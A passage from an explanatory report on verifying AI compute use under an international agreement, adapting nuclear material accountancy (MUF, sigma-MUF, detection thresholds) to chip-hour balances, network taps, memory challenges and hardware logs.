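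MUF at an honestly run nuclear plant with good measurements and few losses should fall on either side of zero, whereas unaccounted chip-hours at an honestly run data centre will usually be positive, because incomplete verification can only push them up. A negative result would also be suspicious. If the inspector accepted 200 million chip-hours of declared work at the example site and the meters showed 20 million idle, the total would exceed the available hours by 4 million. Either the operator had claimed work that never took place, or somebody had made a mistake converting work to hours.

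### Crediting work by assuming it ran efficiently

That conversion is the hardest part of the calculation. An inspector may be able to confirm that a declared training run produced a certain model, for instance by re-executing parts of it, without learning how many chip-hours it needed. Baker and colleagues offer three methods for closing the gap with sensors outside the chips. (The secure processors that Petrie and colleagues propose would count operations on the chips instead.)

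One method is to assume that the operator ran the declared work efficiently. The inspector counts the active chip-hours, which at the example site are 216 million minus 20 million, or 196 million. The declared work then receives this much credit:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)

MFU measures utilisation excluding repeated operations. A chip at the example site has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour, so at 40 per cent MFU it completes 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. If the operator declares 2.736 × 10^26 operations and the inspector verifies them, they account for 190 million chip-hours.

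The inspector can calculate the declared operations from the model's design and the amount of data, or re-run parts of the work with software or hardware counters. To check the peak rate, the inspector can compare the operator's chips with known reference chips, or strip one of the operator's chips layer by layer and scan its circuits. The MFU is much harder to establish, because the inspector needs to know how efficiently the operator could have run the work. Results from similar work on similar clusters give a rough answer, and a theoretical model of the workload may give a better one. Baker and colleagues expect significant uncertainty may remain.

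A small error in the assumed MFU has a large effect on the balance. Suppose the inspector assumes 40 per cent, but the operator has secretly found a way to reach 50 per cent. The declared work then takes only 152 million chip-hours, while the inspector credits the operator with 190 million. The operator can hide the difference of 38 million chip-hours, which is more than six times the visible remainder. An operator who reached only 41 per cent could still hide about 4.6 million.

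Baker and colleagues therefore want a deliberately high estimate of efficiency, but this creates problems for honest operators. If the inspector assumed 50 per cent and the operator had achieved 40 per cent, the balance would show 44 million chip-hours unaccounted for. They suggest using the best efficiency achievable in practice, which is well below the theoretical maximum, and offering technical help to operators who fall short of it. A state might object to giving a rival such help. Baker and colleagues reply that the operator could pay for it out of the savings, and that the possible gains are limited because training runs already commonly reach about 50 per cent. Because such efficiency is common, however, an inspector who assumed 40 per cent for training would be taking a considerable risk.

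### Estimating operations from power

The inspector could instead estimate the arithmetic from the electricity the chips use, and draw up the whole balance in operations. The total is:

Total hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

At time t, the chips draw P(t) watts of power and perform E(t) operations per joule of energy (one watt for one second). The integral multiplies the two at every moment and adds up the results over the period.

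Suppose each working chip at the example site draws a steady 800 watts and performs 5 × 10^11 operations per joule. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 40 per cent of its peak. Over 196 million active chip-hours, the chips perform about 2.822 × 10^26 operations in total.

The inspector compares this total with the operations that the declared work explains:

Hardware operations accounted for = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

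HFU also includes the repeated operations. The most cautious assumption is that nothing was repeated, so HFU ÷ MFU equals 1. The declared work then accounts for 2.736 × 10^26 operations, which leaves 8.6 × 10^24. This agrees with the balance in chip-hours because the example uses the same 40 per cent throughout.

In practice, E(t) would be the weak point. It can vary with memory traffic, clock speed and temperature, and Baker and colleagues also list leakage in idle circuits, hardware wear and even the particular numbers being multiplied. At the example site, a 3 per cent error in E(t) would be about as large as the whole remainder.

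They think it may be feasible to estimate E(t) with small errors for any given workload. But the inspector has to find out whether the chips ran the declared workload, and the same power reading can fit both training and inference. They propose letting the operator account for each chip by producing the results of one of the possible workloads. They would also assume that operators want as many useful operations as their power supply and cooling allow. This seems reasonable for training, but a company that runs a chatbot may accept less output from each chip to give faster replies.

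Better measurements would help only with P(t). To measure each chip's power accurately, engineers might have to redesign the servers and fit a device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. The inspector would still have to estimate how much arithmetic the chips had done with that power.

Repeated operations add to the uncertainty. If recomputation increased the hardware operations for the declared work by a tenth and the inspector didn't allow for it, an honest operator would appear to have an extra 2.7 × 10^25 unexplained operations, more than three times the original remainder. The inspector could correct for this by using a higher ratio of HFU to MFU, up to whatever cap the rules set. Inference largely avoids the problem, so the power method suits inference better than training.

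For training, an inspector cannot combine the cautious assumptions behind the two methods, because an operator could not be expected to satisfy both. The efficiency method assumes the highest practical MFU, which developers often reach with the help of recomputation, while the strictest version of the power method assumes no recomputation.

### Matching physical signatures

A training job and an inference service may leave different patterns in a data centre's power use and network traffic. For example, a group of chips that trains a model together might draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, over and over again. Baker and colleagues call such a pattern a physical signature. An inspector who knew what signature each verified job should produce could look for it in the sensor records:

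Chip-hours accounted for = active chip-hours whose signature matches a verified job

At the example site, the meters would show 196 million active chip-hours, and the inspector might find the expected patterns in 190 million of them. The method requires continuous records of power or data traffic, detailed enough to tell one job from another, and a reliable idea of what each job should look like, but not a figure for MFU or operations per joule.

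The inspector could obtain that pattern by running the declared job on similar chips in a cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues warn that tampered hardware could undermine the comparison. The operator might instead calculate the expected pattern from a model of the workload.

An operator could also try to fake a signature. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might condense a declared job so that it uses fewer chip-hours but leaves the same pattern, and they recommend research into whether this would work. If an operator could do a job declared at 190 million chip-hours in 150 million chip-hours, and fill the other 40 million with secret work that looked the same from outside, the balance would show nothing unusual. For a similar reason, Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work by its power use when the opponent is a well-resourced state. They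 suggest it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same site.

Signatures may be most useful as a check on the efficiency method. An operator who found a faster way to train a model would probably have changed the software, and Baker and colleagues point out that this change could produce an unexpected signature. The inspector would then have a reason to reconsider the assumed MFU. For training, combining the two methods looks more promising than estimating from power alone, although an operator who could both improve the software and disguise the change would still defeat the combined check.

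### Balances that cannot fail to close

A balance can detect a loss only if each entry is determined independently of the others. The IAEA's 1982 manual warns against by-difference accounting, in which the operator calculates one of the entries by subtracting the others. The manual calls the result "a meaningless MUF".

For example, suppose the operator of the plutonium plant never measured the waste and entered whatever figure made the books balance. With 1.5 kg at the start, 400.6 kg delivered, 395.9 kg of product and 1.3 kg at the end, the waste entry would be 4.9 kg and MUF would be zero. Now suppose somebody took 8 kg of the product, a significant quantity, before the operator measured it. The product entry would fall to 387.9 kg, the waste entry would rise to 12.9 kg, and MUF would still be zero. An inspector might notice the surprising amount of waste, but couldn't detect the loss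 from MUF.

In computing, the same mistake is most likely to occur with idle time. If the operator of the example site declared 190 million chip-hours of work and described the rest as idle, the idle entry would be 26 million. Available hours minus idle time minus declared use would then be exactly zero, even if 6 million of the supposedly idle hours had been used for a secret model. An auditor could detect those hours from the balance only if somebody measured idle time separately. An entry for "maintenance" or "overhead" would cause the same problem if nobody had a separate record of it.

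The efficiency method contains a less obvious version of the trap. Suppose the inspector asks the operator what MFU the chips achieved, and the operator divides the declared operations by the most that the active chips could have done in 196 million hours. The result, 38.8 per cent, looks plausible. But if the inspector puts it into the formula, the declared work appears to account for all 196 million chip-hours, and the 6 million disappear. The MFU therefore has to come from other clusters, a theoretical model or a separate test.

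The other methods are open to the same error. In the power method, an operator could choose a ratio of HFU to MFU of about 1.03, which would attribute the whole remainder at the example site to recomputation. In the signature method, an inspector might take the expected pattern from the site's own power records for the same period, which would include any secret work running at the time.

The accounts can still include estimates. Nuclear operators estimate hold-up using models based on experiments, regular maintenance and material recovered from similar plants during dismantling. If a model is wrong, the error appears in MUF. A data centre could likewise estimate the time lost to crashes from the failure rates of similar clusters. If the example site claimed 6 million chip-hours lost to crashes and similar sites typically lost 2 million, the inspector would credit 2 million and ask about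 the other 4 million.

Each batch of nuclear material in the IAEA's reports has a code for its measurement basis, which shows whether the operator measured it in that area, relied on a measurement from another area, or carried forward an earlier measurement without repeating it. A computing account could have similar codes for hours that came from a meter, a re-run job, a calculation or experience at other sites, which would help an inspector spot entries of the wrong kind. It should have no code for hours that the operator obtained by subtraction, because those belong in the unaccounted row.

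## Why finished computation cannot be measured again

The balance for chip-hours has no term for a physical inventory, because nobody can store a chip-hour. This saves the inspector two measurements, but it also removes the step that nuclear accounting depends on most. The argument has three premises:

- A material balance area is, by definition, one whose physical inventory somebody can determine when necessary.
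- Stocktaking is possible because nuclear material persists. Unless it decays or undergoes a nuclear reaction, plutonium that entered a plant is either still there or somewhere else.
- Computing does not persist. Once a chip has carried out an operation, no quantity of that operation remains in the building.

An account of computing therefore can't fully meet the definition, although an account of chips can, because an inspector can count the chips on any day. Evidence about last month's computing has to come from records made last month, unless the work left some measurable trace.

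### What a stocktaking does

In nuclear accountancy, a physical inventory closes the balance. In the earlier example of a plutonium plant, the books showed 2.4 kg and the clean-out found 1.3 kg. A data-centre inspector can subtract idle time and verified use from the available chip-hours, but can't check the remainder against a physical inventory.

The material balance equation still works without a stock. If a nuclear plant were empty at the start and end of a period, both inventories would be zero and MUF would equal deliveries minus shipments. The balance for chip-hours has the same form. However, the site that received the plant's shipments could still weigh them, while nobody can measure chip-hours after they have been used.

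A stocktaking also doesn't depend on the records of what came and went. Suppose somebody secretly removes 2 kg of plutonium from a vessel and doesn't record it. The books stay the same, but at the next stocktaking the vessel holds 2 kg less than it should. Now suppose that 2,000 chips run a secret job for a weekend while an accomplice disables their meters. The job uses 96,000 chip-hours, but inspectors who count the chips on Monday will find every one in its rack.

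Inspectors can measure nuclear material again if a result is doubtful. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. The IAEA also lets operators correct an old entry when they have a better measurement. A plant that discovers in autumn that its scales were wrong in spring can reweigh the same cans, if it still has them, but a data centre with faulty electricity meters can only estimate the correct readings. Rerunning a recorded job does not solve this, because it uses new chip-hours and shows what the job produces, not what the chips were doing in spring.

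Finally, a stocktaking gives the next period a measured starting balance, so old bookkeeping errors don't carry over. Accountants still add up material unaccounted for (MUF) over successive periods, in case somebody is taking a little each time. An account of chip-hours also starts afresh each period, but its balance is set to zero without any inspection. It would be zero even if the operator had a half-trained secret model saved on a drive and planned to continue training it the next day.

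Nuclear inspectors sometimes accept a substitute for measurement. Some reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, so the IAEA has an inventory check that leaves out the fuel in the closed core if the core has been under seal since the previous check. The seal only postpones the measurement, because the fuel will still be there when somebody opens the core.

### Models, electricity and other traces

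The most obvious trace of computing is a trained model. An undeclared model on a data centre's drives would be good evidence of undeclared activity, but poor evidence of how much computing somebody had used, or where.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word) of training data. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 4.2 × 10^23 operations for a trillion tokens and 6.3 × 10^24 for 15 trillion. Both versions would take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so their size wouldn't show which one had more training. Testing their abilities might, but the results also depend on the quality of the data and the training method.

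The operator can also make a hundred copies of the model without training it again, or delete it, which nobody can do with 8 kg of plutonium. And a lot of computing produces no new model. Inference may leave only text, and a failed experiment may leave nothing worth keeping. So if inspectors find no secret model, they can't conclude that the chips did no secret work.

Electricity bills are another possible trace, and the power company keeps them independently of the operator. If each of the 2,000 chips in the weekend example drew 800 watts, the secret job would have used about 77 megawatt-hours. This could stand out at a small site. At a site with 100,000 such chips running all weekend, it would be 2 per cent of the chips' consumption, which an operator could easily blame on a change in workload. The bill also relies on metering done at the time, so if the power company's meter was faulty,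 nobody can measure that weekend's electricity again.

### Could worn chips show how much they were used?

Chips do change physically with use. One form of wear raises a transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage needed to switch it on. According to *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the shift approaches 50 millivolts after about ten years, by which time the transistor no longer works properly. If an inspector could convert this wear into hours of use, it would serve as something like a car's mileage counter.

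Experiments on much simpler chips give the idea some support. Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, studied 154 small circuit boards at a shared research facility in France. When a board is switched on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1. Tiny manufacturing differences make most cells favour one value, and use gradually changes how strongly they favour it. The researchers recorded 1,000 start-up patterns from each board and trained software to estimate how long the board had been in use. The mean error was 24 per cent. Some of that error may have arisen because the reference figures were the hours users had booked the boards, not the hours they had run them.

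With an error of that size, a chip used for 12 months could easily look as if it had been used for 9 or 15. Averaging over thousands of chips would reduce the random part of the error, but not a bias that affected them all. Temperature could cause such a bias. *GreenDynaMix* (2026) uses a standard formula for how much faster a hot chip wears:

Acceleration factor = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the higher one, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy of the wear process, assumed to be 0.7 electronvolts, and k is Boltzmann's constant. On these assumptions, a chip at 80°C wears about four times as fast as one at 60°C, so an operator with better cooling could do much more work for the same wear. Lanzieri and colleagues point out that some of the wear may also reverse when the voltage is removed.

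Engineers could build a wear sensor into the chip instead. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that some sensors could tell used chips from new ones with more than 99 per cent accuracy within a month of moderate use, but its authors knew of no systems that included them. Detecting that a chip has been used is also much easier than measuring how many hours it has run.

No one appears to have published a test of whether wear on AI chips can show how much they have been used, so the idea is speculative. Measuring wear might one day expose a gross lie, such as a claim that heavily used chips had spent two years in storage. It seems far too imprecise to detect the 3 per cent of chip-hours unaccounted for in the earlier example, and it could not show which jobs had caused the wear.

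### Nuclear cases that come close

Nuclear inspectors also have to account for past activity, and sometimes they rely on records of it. For example, a reactor's operator uses power records to calculate how much plutonium the reactor has made. Suppose a reactor makes 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. If it runs at 40 megawatts for 250 days, it makes 9 kg. If the operator records only 200 of those days, the calculated amount is 7.2 kg.

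The power record is false, and nobody can rerun the past 250 days, but the other 1.8 kg of plutonium is still in the fuel. If a reprocessing plant later dissolves that fuel, it will measure more plutonium than the reactor's books recorded. Until then, inspectors can get a rougher indication from the fuel's radiation. By contrast, an operator who hides 50 days of computing leaves no surplus for somebody else to find.

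Enrichment has a unit that is remarkably similar to the chip-hour. Separative work measures the effort needed to divide uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste, called tails, with less:

Separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. A centrifuge plant has a limited capacity for separative work each year, and any capacity it doesn't use is lost. The same capacity can serve peaceful or forbidden ends. With natural uranium as feed and tails of 0.25 per cent uranium-235, it takes about 5,800 units of separative work to make a tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent. The same work could produce about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly a significant quantity.

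An inspector can't weigh separative work after it has been done, but can weigh the uranium. Producing those 28 kg would take about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium and leave 5.4 tonnes of tails. If the feed came from the plant's declared stock and the operator secretly removed the product, the accounts would be short by 28 kg of uranium, including 25 kg of uranium-235.

A more careful operator could bring in undeclared feed and take out both the product and the tails. The declared uranium would then balance perfectly, much as a data centre's books could balance if they omitted some chips and their work. But the operator would have to get tonnes of uranium past the inspectors' cameras in both directions. Inspectors also wipe surfaces inside enrichment plants with cloths, which a laboratory can test for tiny particles of highly enriched uranium. A secret computing job needs only data and electricity,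 and it leaves no particles for inspectors to collect.

Nuclear archaeology is the nuclear method closest to what an inspector of computing would want. Some reactors contain large blocks of graphite with traces of other elements, such as boron. Over a reactor's life, neutrons change the proportions of the isotopes in those traces. Scientists can sample the blocks to estimate the reactor's total exposure to neutrons, and from that how much plutonium it has made, even if the operating records are lost or false.

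This method does measure past activity, and it works because the altered atoms stay in the reactor. But it gives a lifetime total, so a small percentage error can be important. If a reactor had made 1,000 kg of plutonium, a 5 per cent uncertainty would be 50 kg, or about six significant quantities. The nearest equivalent in a chip is wear, which is a much less stable record than a ratio of isotopes in graphite.

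### Fixing the record with network taps

An inspector who can't measure computing afterwards can instead collect evidence while it is happening. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes doing this mainly with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The paper assumes that the operator and the inspector represent rival states, so neither trusts the other's chips.

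The procedure has four steps:

1. A tap on each link between the monitored servers and the outside world turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaving with them. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
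3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and lists which hashes belong to which jobs.
4. The inspector later chooses some of the hashes. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed facility on the site, which checks the data and reruns the work.

Each hash commits the operator to the original traffic. The operator can't later replace that traffic with data that looks more innocent, because the new data would not match the hash. If the original is missing, the operator fails the check.

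This has some of the benefits of a stocktaking. Inspectors can return to the same evidence years later, perhaps with better software, for as long as the operator is required to keep it. It is also separate from the operator's later account of events. But the commitments do not account for all computation, because a job that sends nothing through a tap produces no hash.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own tap design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They write that taps at the edge of a data centre do not directly prevent secret work, but make it hard to get the results out. In the weekend example, the 2,000 chips could have trained on data already inside the data centre and saved the result to a local drive, and every hash would still match the declared traffic.

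Taps at the edge are a much better defence against training a model for use elsewhere than against asking a model already inside a few important questions. An operator might try to send data past the taps by other means, such as radio signals or small changes in the power supply. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to hold such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a 140-gigabyte model would take about 35 years to leave the building, while a thousand-word answer from a secret inference job, at about 48,000 bits, would take less than a minute.

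Cankaya and colleagues suggest capturing more data by adding taps inside the data centre, on the links between servers, where chips exchange intermediate results. A large training run can't easily avoid those links, though a job that fits on one server can. According to Cankaya, the taps would probably have to record random samples because training traffic is so heavy.

To rule out hidden work, Cankaya would have the inspector simulate how much memory and processing the declared jobs needed and compare this with what the hardware could provide. If the declared jobs had kept the chips fully occupied, no others could have run. This is compute accounting again, because the inspector still has to subtract declared use from the total, though the hashes make the entries for that use more reliable.

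### Challenging and wiping memory

Cankaya writes that taps capture "flow" while memory probes examine "state". This is close to the nuclear distinction between transfers and inventory, so memory challenges are the most promising place to look for the stocktaking that AI compute auditing lacks.

In a memory challenge, the inspector asks a server for a randomly chosen piece of the data it is supposed to hold and times the answer. A server takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own main memory. Fetching the data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, so a late answer suggests that the data was somewhere else.

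The inspector can also use challenges to show that a server has no room for hidden data. The operator fills all the server's memory and storage with random numbers that can't be compressed, and the inspector asks for random samples. If every answer is correct and on time, there should be no space left for a secret model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a pod of servers and hours for its built-in drives.

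Wiping is a little like cleaning out a plutonium plant before a stocktaking, and it could let the next period start fresh. Suppose the operator has to wipe everything once a week and then reload the declared models through a tapped link. A secret training run on 2,000 chips could make at most 336,000 chip-hours of progress before losing it, less than 8 per cent of the 4.32 million needed for the forbidden run in the earlier examples. To finish within a week, the operator would need almost 26,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide from the electricity meters. The operator could try to reload the unfinished model disguised as declared data, but the tap would commit the operator to that data, and the inspector could ask to examine it.

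This protection is still mostly theoretical. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could distinguish data in one server's memory from data in another's. Drives may also have spare capacity that the operator cannot erase. Weekly interruptions would be expensive for a company serving customers.

Memory challenges also measure stored data rather than computing. An inspector who finds no secret model on Monday still doesn't know how heavily the chips were used on Sunday. If the secret job was inference, wiping the memory is too late once the output has been sent out of the building.

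### Logs and counters

A tamper-evident log would record what the chips did as they did it. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing or removing an old entry creates a mismatch. If the inspector regularly receives the latest hash, the operator can't replace the whole log undetected either.

The log's completeness still depends on the device that writes it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) reports that even advanced chips such as Nvidia's H100 have no built-in sealed logs, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress their counters. The paper adds that researchers have repeatedly broken the security of the protected processor areas that might otherwise keep such counters safe.

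Monfared and colleagues tested a way to detect activity without trusting the chip or its host computer. The inspector sends the chip a task at a random time and measures how long it takes to return a result. Some tasks need many calculations at once, some need a long chain of steps that extra processors cannot shorten, and some use the matrix arithmetic that AI models rely on. A chip that is busy with other work may respond late. Such tests could help confirm that supposedly idle chips are idle, but they only show what a chip is doing at the time of the test. The researchers describe them as indicators of use rather than proof.

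A trustworthy running total inside each chip would be the best substitute for a physical inventory. The secure processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could perhaps provide one. An inspector could read the total at the end of each month, compare it with the operator's declarations, read it again if in doubt, and use it as the next month's opening figure. This would do almost everything that a stocktaking does, as long as the counter worked without interruption and nobody could bypass it. If somebody switches the counter off for a weekend, the chip's work during those two days will never appear in the total, whereas inspectors can still weigh plutonium after a scale has been off for a weekend.

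### When the monitoring fails

Equipment fails even when nobody is cheating. A log that adds an entry every minute would show when it had stopped, but not what the chips did during the gap. If a camera or seal breaks in a nuclear store, inspectors can measure the material again. This takes time and money, but it can restore what they knew before.

A data centre has no such remedy. If all the monitoring at the example site with 100,000 chips failed for six hours, 600,000 chip-hours would pass unobserved. That is a tenth of the 6 million chip-hours left unaccounted for over the 90 days. The power company's meter might show that the site had been busy, but without the other records nobody could establish what the chips had computed.

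Duplicate meters and taps with separate power supplies would make total failures rarer. The operator could also agree to switch the chips off whenever monitoring stopped, and the power company's meter could confirm that it had. Baker and colleagues mention shutdowns as an emergency measure during investigations and warn that they could be very expensive. A cheaper rule would be to count every unmonitored chip-hour as unaccounted for, whatever the cause. Honest operators would sometimes have hours counted against them for faults they did not cause, but nobody could gain hidden computing time by unplugging the monitoring equipment.

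## Measurement error and the smallest shortfall an inspector can detect

The example data centre with 100,000 chips had 6 million chip-hours unaccounted for after 90 days. To judge whether that is a lot, an inspector needs to know how accurate the other entries are. If they are accurate to within 1 million chip-hours, the operator needs to explain the shortfall, but if they could be off by 20 million, the shortfall may be only measurement error. Nuclear accountants use a statistical test to answer this question whenever they close a balance. They can also use the test to work out in advance how large a loss they could expect to detect.

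### Random and systematic error

The IAEA distinguishes between random and systematic error. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, making some results too high and others too low, and it averages out as the number of measurements grows. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, so repeating them doesn't reduce it. A scale that reads 1 per cent high will still read 1 per cent high on the hundredth weighing. Mistakes, such as copying the wrong digit, don't count as measurement error.

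Accountants express the typical size of an error as a standard deviation. If errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the true value and about 95 per cent within two.

Suppose a plant receives 40 batches of plutonium, each weighing 10 kg, and measures each with an error of 1 per cent, or 0.1 kg. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, so it is 0.1 × √40, or about 0.6 kg. If the whole 1 per cent is systematic, every measurement is off in the same direction and the total is off by 4 kg.

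Operators reduce systematic error by measuring an object whose true value they know and correcting the instrument. Some unknown bias always remains, but it may change at each recalibration. If the operator in the example recalibrated after every ten batches, and each recalibration left an independent error of 1 per cent, the error in the total would be about 2 kg instead of 4 kg.

### Combining the errors into sigma-MUF

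Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent of each other, their squares add up:

σ²(MUF) = σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE)

The small plutonium plant from the earlier example had a MUF of 1.1 kg. The measurement errors in the table are plausible but invented. Deliveries have a random error of 1 per cent per batch and a systematic error of 0.5 per cent. Product is easier to measure, with errors of 0.3 and 0.2 per cent, while waste has 10 per cent of each. The inventories have a random error of 10 per cent.

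| Entry | Amount | Random error in the total | Systematic error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 400.6 kg in 40 batches | 0.63 kg | 2.00 kg |
| Product | 395.9 kg in 18 batches | 0.28 kg | 0.79 kg |
| Waste | 3.8 kg in 16 batches | 0.10 kg | 0.38 kg |
| Opening inventory | 1.5 kg | 0.15 kg | – |
| Closing inventory | 1.3 kg | 0.13 kg | – |

The squares add up to about 5.3, so sigma-MUF is the square root of that, or 2.3 kg. The MUF of 1.1 kg is less than half of this and gives no reason for concern.

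Because the errors combine as squares, the largest one, the systematic error in the deliveries, makes up about three-quarters of the sum of squares. Even if the operator eliminated every random error in the plant, sigma-MUF would fall only to 2.2 kg.

Some systematic errors cancel when the same uncalibrated instrument measures the opening and closing inventories. The instrument makes the same relative error in both, and the balance subtracts one inventory from the other. A tank that holds 100 kg at both stocktakings contributes almost nothing to MUF, even if the instrument reads 1 per cent high. Sandia National Laboratories includes a correction for this cancellation in its formula. A balance of chip-hours has no opening or closing stock, so an inspector of computing can't rely on this cancellation.

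### Where the 3.3-sigma rule comes from

The inspector assumes that nothing is missing, so that the true MUF is zero, and tests whether the observed MUF is too large for measurement error to explain. The test can raise an alarm when nobody has taken anything (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when somebody has (a missed detection). The inspector chooses an acceptable false-alarm probability and sets the alarm threshold to match.

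With a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent and a detection probability of 95 per cent, the calculation has three steps:

1. If nothing is missing, MUF varies around zero with standard deviation σ. Only 5 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the threshold is 1.645σ.
2. If an amount M is missing, MUF varies around M instead, with the same σ. To have a 95 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, M must be another 1.645σ above it.
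3. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is therefore 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, give the general form:

Detection probability = Φ[M ÷ σ − U(1 − α)]

Here α is the false-alarm probability, Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations, and U is the inverse of Φ, so U(0.95) is 1.645.

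At the small plutonium plant, the threshold is 3.8 kg and the smallest detectable loss is 7.6 kg, just under the significant quantity of 8 kg. A thief who took 3.8 kg would have an even chance of escaping notice, because random error is as likely to push MUF below the threshold as above it. The threshold and the detectable loss are easy to confuse, and quoting the threshold as the system's capability understates the smallest detectable loss by half.

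The figures of 5 and 95 per cent are conventions. In the 1970s, an advisory group to the IAEA recommended a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). The IAEA's current glossary gives 1 per cent as an example false-alarm probability, which raises the detectable loss to 3.97σ. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, puts the usual threshold at 2σ to 3σ. At 3σ, false alarms almost disappear, but the detectable loss rises to about 4.6σ.

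Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues instead that people should tolerate more false alarms for plutonium, as they have at airports since the attacks of September 2001. But raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent lowers the detectable loss by only about a quarter, from 3.29σ to 2.49σ. Halving σ would halve the detectable loss without adding false alarms.

### Expected errors at nuclear plants

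The IAEA publishes the measurement error it expects in a material balance at each of several kinds of plant. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience and considers them achievable in normal operation. Multiplying each value by 3.29 gives the smallest detectable loss as a share of the material in the balance.

| Type of plant | Expected error (one standard deviation) | Smallest detectable loss |
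|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 13% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% | 82% |

Measurement error grows with the amount of material that passes through the plant, so even a 1 per cent error can be large in absolute terms. With that error, a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year has a sigma-MUF of 80 kg. The alarm threshold is then about 132 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If somebody took a single significant quantity of 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had taken anything. To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably, the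 operator would have to measure the year's plutonium to within 0.03 per cent.

Lyman reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the smallest loss an inspector could detect at the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. With a measurement error of 1 per cent and annual stocktaking, it was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

Lyman describes how the IAEA once allowed for this by setting an "accountancy verification goal" based on what its instruments could detect at a particular plant, instead of on the amount needed for a bomb. The goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991, a change that did not itself improve the measurements. Some people regarded this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suggests that it may also have hidden how little conventional accounting could detect.

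### The same test on chip-hours

At the example data centre, the inspector credited the operator with 190 million chip-hours of verified work. Suppose the standard deviation of that figure is 5 per cent, or 9.5 million chip-hours. The chip register gives the available hours almost exactly. If the 20 million idle hours also have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, or 1 million, the combined standard deviation rises only from 9.5 to 9.55 million.

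With σ at 9.5 million chip-hours, the alarm threshold is 15.6 million and the smallest detectable loss is about 31 million. At 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, that loss is 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The observed shortfall of 6 million chip-hours would not cause an alarm.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that such a site has done no secret work. An inspector of computing should therefore state the limits of accuracy along with the result, as the IAEA has to. With limits of two standard deviations, the statement would be "6 million chip-hours, plus or minus 19 million". Readers could then see that the result was compatible with anything from no secret work to 25 million chip-hours of it.

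If the agreement forbids secret training runs above 10^25 operations, as in an earlier example, a run at the limit would take about 6.9 million chip-hours at this site. With a 5 per cent error, the inspector has an 18 per cent chance of detecting such a run. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the inspector would have to reduce σ to 2.1 million chip-hours (6.9 million ÷ 3.29), which is 1.1 per cent of the verified work. That is roughly the accuracy the IAEA expects when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its material balance.

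A site ten times as large would need ten times the relative accuracy. With a million chips and 1.9 billion verified chip-hours, a 5 per cent error would make the smallest detectable loss 313 million chip-hours, or 4.5 × 10^26 operations. The forbidden run would still take only 6.9 million chip-hours. To detect it, the inspector would have to verify the declared work to within 0.11 per cent, which is a smaller error than the IAEA expects at any type of plant it lists.

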